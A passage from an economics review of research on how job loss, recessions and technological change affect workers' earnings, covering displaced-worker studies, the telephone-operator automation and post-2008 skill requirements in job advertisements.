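Huckfeldt's explanation is that employers become choosier. Filling a skilled job has a fixed cost, so an employer hires only people skilled enough to earn it back. In a recession each worker brings in less, so the employer needs a more skilled one to cover the same cost. Someone who would barely have qualified in a good year looks for simpler work instead. Skills grow slowly in simpler work and fade during unemployment (by about 4 percent a quarter in his model), so a short downturn can keep a person out of skilled jobs long after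 it ends. He cites research on job advertisements after 2008 as evidence that employers become choosier.

His model reproduces 71 percent of the rise in losses that Davis and von Wachter found between years of low and high unemployment, and 44 percent of the rise between expansions and recessions. Without the simpler jobs, the model reproduces only 25 and 17 percent.

Downward moves explain less of the recession effect in the survey results than in the model. If three more people in every hundred move down and each loses an extra 13 percent, the average loss grows by only 0.4 percent of pay. Most of the recession effect must come from larger losses among people who would have moved down anyway, or among everyone. Huckfeldt's estimates for people who had lost their jobs more than two years earlier suggest both. Losing a job in a recession rather than an expansion lowered later pay by about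 11 percent for those who had moved down and by about 4 percent for the rest. Since roughly a third had moved down, the 4 percent loss common to both groups made up more than half of the average recession penalty.

The loss of a well-paying employer could explain that shared part. Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2022), in *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, used German social security records from 1975 to 2009, which include daily wages, days worked, occupation and workplace. They studied men aged 24 to 50 with at least three years at a West German workplace of 50 or more employees that closed or cut its staff by at least 30 percent. They matched each man with a worker in the same broad industry who had a similar chance of being laid off, estimated from wages, age, education, tenure and workplace size.

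Earnings losses soon after a layoff were 13 percent at the top of the business cycle and 25 percent at the bottom. Daily pay fell by about 7 percent on average, and by about 13 percent when national unemployment had risen by two points in a year.

Schmieder and colleagues then used people who changed jobs to estimate how much each workplace paid compared with others for the same worker. A workplace pays a premium if people's pay tends to rise when they join and fall when they leave. Lost premiums accounted for about half of the link between rising unemployment and larger pay losses. The men lost jobs at similarly paying workplaces in good years and bad, but in bad years they found new jobs at worse-paying ones. Changes in the kind of worker laid off explained almost none of the larger pay losses in bad years, which is some evidence that Goldman's recession result does not only reflect who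 loses a job in a downturn.

Changing occupation increased the average loss in Germany but did little to explain why losses grew in recessions. This conflicts with Huckfeldt's account, though the two tests differ. Schmieder and colleagues counted any change of occupation, so upward moves could have masked the effect of downward ones. Huckfeldt had no measure of what each employer paid, and some of the people he found in worse occupations had probably also moved to worse-paying firms.

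It is also unclear how far the German result applies to the United States. In Washington State, Lachowska and colleagues traced only 17 percent of the fall in hourly pay to lost employer premiums, compared with about 75 percent of the average pay loss in Germany. Part of the difference arises because the German men more often came from high-paying workplaces. With Washington's mix of moves between high- and low-paying employers, the German share would fall to about 50 percent. The rest of the difference is unexplained. The Washington study covers a single downturn, so it cannot show whether lost premiums account for the gap between good years and bad.

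Long spells out of work are consistent with both explanations. In Germany, the average spell doubled in recessions from a little over two months, and longer spells were the only other factor that helped explain why pay losses grew. About half of their effect on pay came from people taking jobs at lower-paying workplaces. Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, found that people who spent little or no time out of work after a mass layoff lost nothing on average, while those with long spells had large and lasting losses. People who find work quickly may have had better prospects to begin with, so getting everyone into a job quickly would not remove the whole loss.

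### Are the estimated losses too large?

The economist Robert Hall, commenting on Davis and von Wachter's paper in the same volume, objected that firms choose whom to lay off. They have a reason to drop people paid more than their work is worth, whose pay would have slipped over time even without the layoff. If that were the main explanation for the losses, the workers the firm kept should be underpaid, and their earnings should later catch up. In von Wachter's records, the earnings of those who stayed were flat relative to those of workers at other firms. Hall thought this impressive but not conclusive, because staying at a troubled firm may have held their pay down just enough to hide the catching up. He accepted that mass layoffs cause large losses for at least a few years but was less sure that they cause permanent ones.

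Another test compares everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who kept their jobs, with everyone at other firms, so the result doesn't depend on whom the firms chose to lay off. The estimated losses are similar after adjusting for the share of workers who lost their jobs.

Krolikowski (2018), in *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers*, criticised the common practice of comparing displaced workers with people who never lose a job. One job loss often leads to another, and this method counts the effects of later losses as effects of the first. When he included people with later job losses in the comparison group, the estimated long-run loss in an American household survey fell from 25 percent to as little as 5 percent.

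This criticism applies less to Davis and von Wachter, whose comparison workers had to keep their jobs for only three years. Adding people who left their firms in those years for other reasons, including quits and smaller layoffs, would cut the losses by about a quarter. The German comparison workers could leave or lose their jobs at any time after matching, and the losses were still about 15 percent of earnings after ten years.

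Overstating the losses also matters less when comparing good and bad years. If the method added half a year of earnings to every estimate, the true losses would be 0.9 years in good years and 2.3 in bad ones, instead of 1.4 and 2.8, and the gap would be the same. The comparison would be misleading only if the method overstated losses more in bad years, which is possible if layoffs in a recession more often lead to further layoffs.

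### Whether long-serving men represent everyone

The men in the main sample made up only about a third of male workers aged 50 or under in the industries studied. Richard Rogerson, who also commented on the paper, said that layoffs in recessions affect more long-serving workers, who tend to lose more, so part of the recession effect could come from a change in who is laid off. Davis and von Wachter's separate estimates for other groups are relevant to both points.

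| Group, all with at least three years' tenure | Loss in expansions (years of earnings) | Loss in recessions (years of earnings) |
|---|---|---|
| Men 50 or under (main sample) | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Men 50 or under with six or more years' tenure | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Women 50 or under | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Men aged 21 to 30 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Men aged 31 to 40 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Men aged 41 to 50 (losses over 15 years) | 1.7 | 2.2 |

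The recession effect remains large among men with at least six years' tenure, so a shift towards longer-serving workers cannot explain most of it. The effect is even larger for women and for men in their twenties. Young men's losses look big partly because their previous pay was low and would have risen, but even measured against what they would otherwise have earned, their loss rises from 8 percent in expansions to 22 percent in recessions, the largest increase of any age group. So Goldman's finding that younger workers cope better with losing a job to technology may not hold in a deep recession.

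Everyone in the table had spent three years at a larger firm. Davis and von Wachter cite research that found people with less tenure also lose earnings, but they give no twenty-year totals for this group.

The average can also obscure large differences between workers' losses. *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) studied workers from West German firms that closed between 2000 and 2005, comparing each one with a separate group of similar workers elsewhere. The most common loss over five years was only about three months of earnings, or $15,000 for someone earning $60,000 a year. Nearly a quarter of the workers earned more than their comparison group, while a small group with catastrophic losses accounted for most of the average. Earlier American research cited by Davis and von Wachter found that the median worker lost about as much as the average. If the German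 result holds more widely, few workers would lose close to the average of 2.8 years' earnings, with many losing much less and some far more.

### The recession penalty beside the technology penalty

A worker earning $60,000 who loses a job in a recession rather than an expansion loses about 0.9 years' more earnings over twenty years, or $55,000. The extra recession penalty that Mei and Rindels found for workers displaced by technology looks much smaller. Under the earlier assumptions about second spells of unemployment and time outside the labour force, the longer job search and higher risks of later joblessness would cost this worker about $11,000 on average, a fifth of the penalty common to all displaced workers.

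The true ratio could be quite different. This calculation has no recession figure for pay, so it may understate the technology penalty. The common penalty may be smaller for the people in Goldman's surveys, many of whom had spent less time in the lost job than the men Davis and von Wachter studied.

The long-run pay figures support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Ten years on, Goldman's technology-displaced workers were behind other displaced workers by about 5 percent of their starting pay, or $3,000 a year on a $60,000 salary. In Davis and von Wachter's study, men laid off in recessions were behind those laid off in expansions by 5 to 10 percent of previous pay, or $3,000 to $6,000 a year on the same salary. So the state of the job market may affect a displaced bookkeeper's later pay at least as much as whether the job was lost because of software or because a client left.

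Whether a recession also widens the gap between the two groups depends on how it harms laid-off workers. If well-paying employers stop hiring, a typist and a builder can both end up at worse-paying firms, and the gap need not change. If employers raise their hiring standards, the typist is likely to suffer more, because fewer typing jobs will remain when the standards ease. Goldman found a wider gap in recessions, which fits the second explanation better, but the lack of hiring at well-paying firms could still account for most of each worker's losses.

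## Workers whose occupations were changed or shrunk by technology

Davis and von Wachter's figures don't show how much of the damage from job loss is due to technology, in good years or bad. Estimates of the damage technology does seem to vary widely. One American study attributes 45 percent of the fall in earnings after a job loss to technological change, while Swedes whose occupations shrank lost only 2 to 5 percent of their earnings over 28 years. Much of the difference comes from counting different groups of people, since many workers in a shrinking occupation never lose a job.

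### When employers start asking for new skills

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, measured technological change by what employers ask for in nearly all online job advertisements. In a short summary with the same title, they describe the measure as the growth in computer and software requirements within each occupation, which they plot for 2007 to 2017. They then looked up the lost occupation of each displaced worker in the government's Displaced Worker Survey. Workers from the occupations where requirements had grown fastest had the largest earnings losses, and losses were much smaller where requirements had changed less.

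The 45 percent is a share of the earnings loss, not of total earnings. For example, if displaced workers lost 10 percent of their earnings on average and would have lost 5.5 percent without the technological change, technology would account for 4.5 of the 10 percentage points.

This share looks close to Goldman's, but Goldman's covers only workers displaced from shrinking occupations, for whom about half of the ten-year gap was associated with the occupation's decline. If these workers made up a tenth of all displaced workers and fell 10 points behind, while the others fell 5 points behind, the average gap would be 5.5 points, and technology would account for only half a point of it, or 9 percent. Braxton and Taska's share is probably so much larger because it includes occupations that technology changed without shrinking. An accountant in a growing occupation can still find that every new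 opening requires unfamiliar software. Mei and Rindels would probably have counted this accountant among the other displaced workers, so their comparison may understate the harm that technology does.

Technology can reduce the value of a worker's skills for years before a layoff turns this into a loss of income. For example, a bookkeeper's firm may keep using an old accounting program while other firms adopt newer software and require it for the bookkeeping jobs they create. The bookkeeper's pay need not fall, because the firm still needs someone who knows the old program. If the firm closes, however, the bookkeeper has to compete for the new jobs without a skill that most of them require. Other skills, such as checking invoices or dealing with customers, are still useful in other occupations, so the bookkeeper takes work there at lower pay.

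The survey results fit this account. According to the summary, the larger losses in exposed occupations come from people who left them. If new technology had only lowered pay throughout an occupation, people who found new work in it should have lost heavily too. But the people who left may have been weaker candidates for reasons unrelated to software. The lower-paid occupations they moved to were also not necessarily more routine, so this is only indirect evidence for occupational downgrading as Mei and Rindels define it.

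Huckfeldt explains recession losses in a similar way, but employers can relax their higher standards when business recovers, whereas they are unlikely to go back to hiring bookkeepers who can't use current software. Braxton and Taska's *Online Appendix* (2022) sets out a simple model in which a cutoff determines where displaced workers search. If the cutoff is a level of skill, a modest rise in requirements mainly hurts people who had only just met the old ones.

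### Technology that replaces tasks or changes them

New software can take over some of an occupation's tasks or give workers better tools for doing them. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues separated these two effects in *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023, revised November 2025) by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of jobs. They then linked the results to American earnings records from 1981 to 2016.

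The researchers used the language model GPT-4 to sort the tasks in official job descriptions into routine and non-routine. They also picked out breakthrough patents, the top tenth on a score for differing from earlier patents and resembling later ones. They classed a breakthrough patent as labour-saving for an occupation if its wording was close to the occupation's routine tasks, and as labour-augmenting, meaning that it should make workers more productive, if its wording was close to the non-routine tasks. For example, they classed patents for automated parking payment as labour-saving for parking attendants, and a patent for estimating construction costs as labour-augmenting for architects.

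A worker's exposure to labour-saving technology in a given year is:

exposure = routine share of the occupation's tasks × log(1 + S)

S is the sum of the similarity scores for that year's breakthrough patents in the worker's industry. The logarithm makes each additional patent add less to exposure. If 80 percent of an occupation's tasks are routine, raising S from 4 to 9 raises exposure only from about 1.3 to 1.8.

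Workers at the 90th percentile of exposure to labour-saving technology earned 2.2 to 2.9 percent less over the next five years than similar workers with median exposure. For someone earning $50,000 a year, that is $5,500 to $7,250 over the five years. More than half of the loss came from cases in which a worker changed employer and earnings fell sharply, which Kogan and colleagues call job destruction and use as a proxy for displacement.

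Kogan and colleagues found that the loss from labour-saving technology was about the same for younger and older workers, for graduates and non-graduates, and at all levels of pay within an occupation. This is hard to reconcile with Goldman's finding that young, graduate and urban workers lost about half as much as others. But Kogan and colleagues averaged over everyone exposed to the technology, including those who kept their jobs, while Goldman's Mei and Rindels looked only at people who had lost theirs.

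Labour-augmenting technology had much more uneven effects. Over a decade, high exposure raised total pay in the affected jobs by 9.1 percent compared with median exposure, mostly because employers hired more people. Yet workers who already held these jobs earned 1 to 1.7 percent less over the next five years. Older and better-paid workers bore most of this loss. The top 5 percent of earners within an occupation and industry lost 4.6 percent, while those in the bottom half lost almost nothing. New entrants gained 2.4 to 4.1 percent relative to similar workers already in these jobs, although this estimate comes from a fairly small sample of people who chose to move.

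This pattern is good evidence that skills can go out of date, because experts in the old method have the most to lose when it changes. It also suggests that experienced workers can be worse off even when their occupation is growing. A count of shrinking occupations, like Goldman's, would not include them.

### Swedes in shrinking occupations

Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, grouped Swedish workers by the occupation they held in 1985 and followed them until 2013, whether or not they lost a job. They counted an occupation as declining if American employment in it fell by more than 25 percent between 1984 and 2016. Using American figures made it less likely that events in the Swedish labour market had caused both the decline and the changes in workers' pay. The declining occupations included typists, telephone operators, machine fitters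 and seamstresses. About 13 percent of Swedish employees worked in declining occupations in 1985, and 8 percent worked in those where technology had probably contributed to the decline.

The main sample was 877,324 people aged 25 to 36 in 1985. Those in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less from 1986 to 2013 than people of the same sex, age, education, earnings and county. The gap was about 2 percent when Edin and colleagues compared only people who also worked in similar occupations and industries. People in declining occupations worked two to six months less, out of an average of about 23 years. Declines linked to technology did about as much harm as other declines.

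The percentages seem small partly because they are shares of 28 years of earnings. The total loss was 1.0 to 2.2 years' pay at the starting level. Discounting it at 5 percent a year, as Davis and von Wachter did, would reduce it to about 0.6 to 1.2 years' pay if the loss were the same every year. The discounted loss is probably smaller than that, because the losses built up gradually. Davis and von Wachter found a loss of 1.4 years' pay for men laid off in good years. The Swedish loss is smaller, but it is an average over everyone in the occupation, including people who never lost a job.

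People in the bottom third of their occupation's pay range did much worse, losing 8 to 11 percent of their earnings and 1.2 to 1.4 years of employment. Edin and colleagues use the example of typists who can become cashiers to show why this is surprising. If changing jobs were easy, the best typists should lose most when typing jobs disappear, because few of them would be equally good cashiers. The results make more sense if finding new work takes time and people who would be good at the new job find it faster. The worst typists would probably be even worse cashiers, or they would have chosen that job in the first place, so they spend the longest looking for work.

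Workers at the bottom of the pay range, and possibly those at the top, were also more likely to leave a declining occupation than those in the middle. In the model that best fits the results, low earners change occupation because they lose their jobs, while high earners leave by choice.

### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

The Swedish occupations shrank over decades, but American telephone operators could lose their work overnight. In 1920, about 2 percent of working women in the United States were operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the network, then began to install mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves. Preparing a telephone exchange for the change took two or three years, but the changeover itself took only a few minutes.

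Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company records and local newspapers to date each city's change to dial telephones. They concentrated on cities of up to 100,000 people, which usually changed all at once. The number of young women working as telephone operators in these cities then fell by 50 to 80 percent.

The researchers traced women who were already working as operators from one census to the next, although many had married and changed their names. Using family trees that genealogists had put online, they followed about 27,000 operators for ten years. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that did not, and both groups with other working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods.

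Ten years later, women from cities that had switched were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to be operators. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Feigenbaum and Gross report that those who still worked were about 10 points more likely to be in lower-paying occupations, and that the typical pay of their occupations was about 5 percent lower. Both pay figures are based on what each occupation usually paid, so they leave out any pay cut within an occupation.

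A 1933 government survey cited by Feigenbaum and Gross describes how 78 displaced operators in two cities were doing after a year. The telephone company had rehired 18 of them, and 33 had found work in other industries. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

Young women who started work after the switch did much better. The switch removed nearly 2 percent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T mainly recruited, but it had no measurable effect on the share of them who worked. More of them became secretaries and typists, at similar pay, and most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Others, especially teenagers, took lower-paid restaurant work. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in wages, though their data could not rule out a change of 10 percent in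 either direction.

The technology did lasting harm to experienced switchboard operators, who had to start again, for example at 35, after years in the job. It did little harm to the women who came after them in the same cities, who could learn to type at 15 instead of becoming operators.

### Why the estimates differ

Employers can shrink an occupation without layoffs only if they have time. Suppose an office needs a quarter fewer typists, and 4 percent of them leave each year to retire or take other work. If the office stops replacing them, it will reach its target in about seven years. An AT&T exchange could not do this as easily, because it needed operators until it switched to the new equipment. Turnover among operators was as high as 40 percent a year, but the equipment could eliminate up to 80 percent of their jobs in a large city.

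Edin and colleagues found smaller losses than studies of displaced workers have, and they say the likely reason is that the occupations declined gradually. Employers could hire fewer people, older workers could retire, and others could find a new job before leaving the old one. By 2013, only 29 percent of the whole Swedish sample still worked in their 1985 occupation, and the share was 11 percentage points lower for people in declining occupations than for similar people in other occupations. Among workers who were 37 to 48 in 1985, slightly earlier retirement accounted for about half of the employment lost.

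The average loss across an occupation can be small even when the workers who lose their jobs suffer large losses. Suppose 20 in every 100 workers in a shrinking occupation lose a job at some point, compared with 10 in every 100 in a stable one, and each job loss costs a worker 20 percent of career earnings. The average earnings gap between the two occupations would be only 2 percent, the bottom of the Swedish range.

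The two studies that average over everyone in an occupation have fairly similar results. Losses were 2 to 5 percent in Sweden over 28 years and 2 to 3 percent for heavily exposed Americans over five years. Strong unions and public retraining may have limited the losses in Sweden, but in an earlier version of their paper, Edin and colleagues found similarly modest losses in the United States, though the estimates were less precise.

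These averages would be a poor guide to the effects of faster change. Edin and colleagues warn that rapid progress in machine learning could replace occupations more quickly than in the period they studied, leaving workers less time to retire or plan a move. The telephone operators are a closer parallel to such a change, but their losses are hard to compare with the others because the early censuses did not record pay.

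### Separating technology from the business cycle

Kogan and colleagues remove most of the effect of recessions from their estimates. In their strictest comparisons, they allow every industry and every occupation to have its own good and bad years. If a recession lowers the pay of all clerks, or of everyone in insurance, the estimated effect of technology excludes that fall. They measure how insurance clerks did after a burst of relevant patents, relative to clerks in other industries and to other insurance workers.

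A slump that hit only insurance clerks could still distort the result. Kogan and colleagues checked for this by predicting exposure from earlier breakthroughs in other fields of technology, and got similar but less precise estimates. Labour-saving technology therefore seems to lower earnings even without a recession. But the main estimates combine good and bad years, so they do not show whether the harm is greater in a downturn.

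The telephone study can also separate the two, because similar cities switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in March 1939. A city's size influenced the date far more than its job market did. Comparing operators already in the job with other women in the same city also removes the effect of a local slump.

Feigenbaum and Gross also tested whether the state of the economy changed the effect on young women entering work. In the cities where the first years of the Great Depression were worst, their employment did fall after the switch to dial, and the effect grew with the depth of the slump. This was probably because employers there were not creating the office and restaurant jobs that had made up for the loss elsewhere. The finding is the most direct evidence in these studies that technology does more harm in a recession,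 but it comes from one exceptionally deep slump and concerns women looking for work rather than operators who had lost their jobs. AT&T also slowed its investment in dial equipment during the Depression, whereas Briggs described firms saving automation layoffs for downturns.

In Sweden, the yearly earnings gap between declining and other occupations was wider in the deep recession of the early 1990s and again in the late 2000s. This evidence is useful because press reports on the Goldman study give no recession figure for pay. But the gap may have widened because employers cut more jobs in declining occupations then, even if each job loss reduced earnings no more than usual. People in declining occupations were also more likely to work in manufacturing, which recessions tend to hit hard. The losses were smaller when Edin and colleagues compared people in similar occupations and industries.

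The business cycle is harder to rule out as an explanation for Braxton and Taska's result. Their measure of changing requirements starts in 2007, just before a deep recession, and Huckfeldt cites evidence that employers became choosier after 2008. The recession may therefore have caused some of the growth in software requirements. By 2017, American unemployment was about as low as it had been in 2007, so employers were less able to be choosy, and a temporary rise in standards should mostly have faded. But if the recession had prompted firms to install new software, they would have kept it, and the higher requirements would have lasted too.

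## Routine jobs in American recessions since the 1980s

The extra harm that Mei and Rindels found in recessions would affect few workers if firms automated at a steady pace, because the American economy spends most of its time growing. It would affect many more if employers put off automation layoffs until a downturn. Since the 1980s, routine jobs have disappeared mainly in recessions, which seems to fit the second possibility. It is harder to show that automation is the reason, because recessions also cut demand for what routine workers produce, and routine-heavy industries in other rich countries have not had the slow job recoveries that American ones have.

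### When the jobs disappeared

Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that essentially all the employment loss in routine occupations happened in downturns. A chart in Briggs's Goldman note of 22 October 2026 shows a similar pattern in the share of Americans who work in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries, machine operators and mechanics. As Lichtenberg describes it, the share held steady while the economy grew, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover.

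Before 1990, total American employment typically grew by a little over 5 percent in the two years after a recession's low point, but since then it has grown by just under 1 percent, according to research cited in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2017). After the early 1980s, routine employment could therefore grow again without regaining its old share, as long as other employment grew just as fast.

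The recovery after 2001 was "jobless", meaning that output picked up well before employment did. Jaimovich and Siu found that the slow return of routine jobs can account for the economy's jobless recoveries. Using quarterly data from 1976 to 2013, Gaggl and Kaufmann found that the behaviour of both routine and non-routine jobs over the business cycle changed around 1990 (*The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, 2019). They estimate that employment would have recovered more strongly after the next three recessions without that change.

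The timing of the losses doesn't prove that employers wait for a recession to replace workers with technology. Suppose technology removes 1 percent of an occupation's jobs every year. Ordinary growth adds 1 percent a year for eight years, and then a recession removes an extra 4 percent a year for two years. Employment stays level for the first eight years and falls by 5 percent a year in the recession, even though technology removes jobs at the same pace throughout.

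Using the share of routine jobs solves only part of this problem. A recession that cut all kinds of work equally would leave the share unchanged, but routine workers are unusually common in manufacturing, which shrinks sharply in recessions. Their share would therefore fall in a recession and rise afterwards even without new technology. A steady loss of routine jobs to technology could cancel out the rise and produce the same downward steps.

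### Why employers might wait

The main economic argument for waiting is that reorganising work costs less when sales are weak. A firm might be able to save $60,000 by moving its invoicing to new software, but have to disrupt its office for a month to do it. In a good year the disruption would cost $80,000 in lost business, so the firm would not switch. In a slump, when some staff have little to do anyway, it would cost only $30,000, and switching would be profitable.

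Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, describe several other explanations. Managers who pursued growth in good years may shift their focus to efficiency. The costs and benefits of layoffs may change. Newer firms may also replace older, less productive ones that close, which changes the mix of jobs without any single employer deciding to automate.

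Mei and a Goldman colleague, David Mericle, gave a similar explanation in October 2025, reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman economists on the Gen Z hiring nightmare* (2025). They said that firms use recessions to restructure and lay off workers in less productive areas, especially after a productivity boom in which they may have hired too many people. They warned that AI's full effect on the labour market might therefore not appear until the next recession.

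Managers may also have personal reasons to keep people on. The political writer Richard Hanania lists several, including having someone to share the blame when things go wrong and not wanting to feel like a bad person for cutting jobs (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). A recession weakens the second motive, since a manager can point to falling sales. But Hanania uses the list to argue that human psychology limits how efficient firms become, which could mean that some never make the cuts.

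There is also reason to expect less automation in a slump, because firms buy less equipment. Graetz and Michaels found that the use of information technology capital rises and falls with the economy, in the United States as elsewhere, and that this pattern did not weaken after 1985. AT&T likewise slowed its investment in dial equipment during the Depression. The two tendencies are compatible if firms install technology in good years and wait for a bad year to cut the staff it has made unnecessary.

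How long a firm waits should depend on how disruptive the change is. In the invoicing example, a firm that could make the change in a weekend would have no reason to wait for a slump. Employers may use AI tools to cut staff in good times as well if the tools require little reorganisation, but they have more reason to wait if they must redesign whole departments.

### Job advertisements after 2008

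Hershbein and Kahn tested whether the recession of 2007 to 2009 changed the skills employers asked for. They used nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, covering 381 American metropolitan areas. If the recession pushed firms to reorganise, skill requirements should have risen most in the areas where it was worst.

Ranking areas by their unemployment rates could have been misleading, because a sudden local demand for new skills might itself put people out of work. Hershbein and Kahn instead predicted each area's job growth from the industries it had before the recession:

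predicted growth = sum over all industries of (the industry's share of local jobs × the industry's national job growth)

They measured the recession's severity by how far this predicted growth fell between 2006 and 2009. A city with many car plants counts as hard hit if car plants did badly across the country, regardless of how its own employers fared. The results compare an area at the 90th percentile of severity with one at the 10th. Between 2007 and 2009, unemployment rose about 2 percentage points more in the harder-hit area.

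The share of advertisements asking for a particular level of education or experience rose about 5 percentage points more in the hard-hit areas. The difference was 2 to 3 points for cognitive skills, such as research or problem solving, and for computer skills. Nationally, the share of advertisements with any education requirement rose much more, from 34 percent in 2007 to an average of 57 percent between 2010 and 2015. But part of the national rise may only reflect changes in which firms advertised online and how they wrote their advertisements, so Hershbein and Kahn relied on differences between areas.

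Most of the difference remained at the end of 2015, long after unemployment in the hard-hit areas had fallen back into line with other areas. This suggests that employers were doing more than taking advantage of the large number of applicants, since they could have relaxed their requirements as that number fell. The firms that raised their requirements early in the recovery were also the ones that kept them high.

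Firms in hard-hit areas also adopted more personal computers after the recession than firms elsewhere, and firms that invested more were more likely to ask for more skills. Neither comparison proves that the computers caused the new requirements, but together they suggest that firms were more likely making a lasting change in how they worked than responding to a temporary change in whom they could attract.

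The effects were very different for factory and office jobs. In the hard-hit areas, layoffs of routine manual workers, such as machine operators, rose sharply early on, and their employment stayed low. Employers did not ask for noticeably more skills from those they still hired. Layoffs of routine office and sales workers rose only modestly, and their employment did not fall relative to other areas. Skill requirements for these jobs rose strongly, and pay rose a little.

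The recession seems to have removed routine factory jobs but upgraded routine office jobs, which are closer to the work AI can do. A clerk laid off in 2009 could still be worse off if the new openings required unfamiliar skills, a problem that Braxton and Taska linked to large earnings losses. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* quotes Hershbein and Kahn's warning that adjusting to such changes is especially hard in a recession, because many people's skills lose value at once.

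The data include no advertisements from 2008 or 2009 and only one year before the recession, 2007, so they can't show whether requirements were already rising faster in the areas that it later hit hardest. Before the recession, employment rates for people with and without a college education had moved similarly in those areas and in less affected ones, which is partly reassuring. Online advertisements also over-represent skilled jobs and growing firms, and they record what employers asked for, which may differ from whom they hired.

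### What Briggs's estimates compare

Briggs used two sets of figures to test whether technology eliminates more jobs when the economy is weak. With the first, he tracked industries after a rise in productivity that seemed to come from new technology. His measure of productivity adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, because otherwise a factory sitting idle in a slump would appear to have worse technology.

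赵 estimates that each 1 percent gain in productivity temporarily raised the unemployment rate by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. A separate estimate for the whole economy gave the same range, with the effect fading after about two years. When national unemployment was rising, the effect in the industry figures was 0.1 to 0.2 points larger, or roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points in total. The same gain in productivity was therefore associated with a rise in unemployment roughly a quarter to two thirds larger.

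This estimate compares productivity gains of the same size, so it doesn't directly show that firms automate more in a downturn. Unemployment depends both on how many people lose their jobs and on how long they take to find new ones. If technology displaces the same number of people in good times and bad, but the average search lengthens from 12 weeks to 18 in bad times, the number unemployed at any moment rises by half. Schmieder and colleagues found that searches in Germany lengthened even more than that in recessions. Briggs's result could therefore come entirely from slower hiring, which would still harm the people displaced.

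In the 25 disrupted occupations on Goldman's October list, employment fell by about another 4 percent for each percentage point that the national unemployment rate rose in the five years after the technology arrived. This figure compares disrupted occupations that faced a weak economy with those that faced a stronger one.

An occupation with 100,000 workers would have 75,000 five years later if it shrank by the average of 25 percent. If national unemployment also rose by 3 percentage points more than usual over the period, the occupation would have about 63,000 workers, with about 12,000 more jobs lost because of the weak economy.

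Some of those jobs would have disappeared even without new technology. If unemployment rises by one point and the labour force stays the same size, total employment falls by about 1 percent. Employment in the disrupted occupations fell by about four times as much. But the list includes dockworkers, shipping clerks, bookbinders and typesetters, whose work depends on how much people ship and print, and both fall in a recession. A fairer test would compare them with occupations that depend equally on trade and printing but that technology did not disrupt.

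Goldman also chose the 25 occupations because technology had greatly reduced the need for labour in them. Zhao reports that the bank treats them as close to an upper limit for what AI might do to the jobs it affects most. The 4 percent figure may therefore be too high for occupations in which technology takes over only a few tasks.

The figures on people leaving these jobs fit the idea that automation caused layoffs better than the hiring figures do. After the technology arrived, the yearly rate at which workers left or lost their jobs rose in 19 of the 25 occupations, by 3.8 percentage points on average. The hiring rate fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. But the departures include people who quit, and these averages combine good and bad years.

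Briggs concluded that a slowdown would probably speed up AI-related job losses and make the downturn worse. He has fairly good evidence that workers in disrupted occupations do worse when the economy is weak, but his evidence that employers deliberately delay automation until those periods is not as good.

### Recoveries outside the United States

If technology caused America's jobless recoveries, similar countries with the same technology should have had them too. Graetz and Michaels tested this with data on 71 recessions between 1970 and 2011 in 17 rich countries, including the United States. They ranked 28 industries by how much routine work they involved. Finance, retail and several kinds of manufacturing came near the top, and agriculture, transport and education near the bottom. They then asked whether the more routine industries regained jobs more slowly after 1985, when firms were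 adopting computers quickly, than before.

Across the 17 countries, they mostly had not. The table shows how growth in hours worked during the first year of recovery changed after 1985 for an industry one standard deviation more routine than average, compared with the average industry. Such an industry would be in roughly the top sixth for routine work.

| | Change after 1985 in the first year of recovery | Margin of error |
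|---|---|---|
| All 17 countries | 0.3 points slower | about 0.6 points either way |
| United States only | 2.0 points slower | about 1.6 points either way |

The American result supports Jaimovich and Siu, but the result for all countries is too small to distinguish from no change. Industries where robots could do more of the work did not have slower recoveries after 1985. Industries that used more information technology had somewhat slower job growth in the first year of recovery, but not in the second.

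Graetz and Michaels conclude that technology is unlikely to be causing jobless recoveries outside the United States. To explain why the United States is different, they mention longer unemployment benefits, which may make people less willing to take a low-paid job, and the decline of unions, which may make it easier for firms to replace workers. American firms may also use technology differently. These explanations can work together. For example, weak unions might allow American employers to automate and lay off workers during a recession, while a French or Swedish employer would have to spread the same layoffs over several years.

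Their test is limited evidence on when automation layoffs happen, because it measures how quickly jobs came back, whereas employers who wait for a downturn would cut jobs during the recession itself. Graetz and Michaels did find some suggestive evidence that recessions themselves became worse after 1985 for workers with a middle level of education, though no worse in routine industries than in others. The test also measures employment across whole industries, so a bank that replaced 100 clerks with 100 analysts during a recession would show no job losses.

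### Weak demand or automation

Even before 1986, more routine industries shrank faster in recessions across the 17 countries, by about 0.7 points a year for each standard deviation in how routine their work was, and the gap did not clearly change afterwards. Automation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the recession losses, since most firms did not have computers before 1986. A simpler explanation is that people put off buying cars, furniture and houses when they are worried about money, and making and selling these things involves a lot of routine work.

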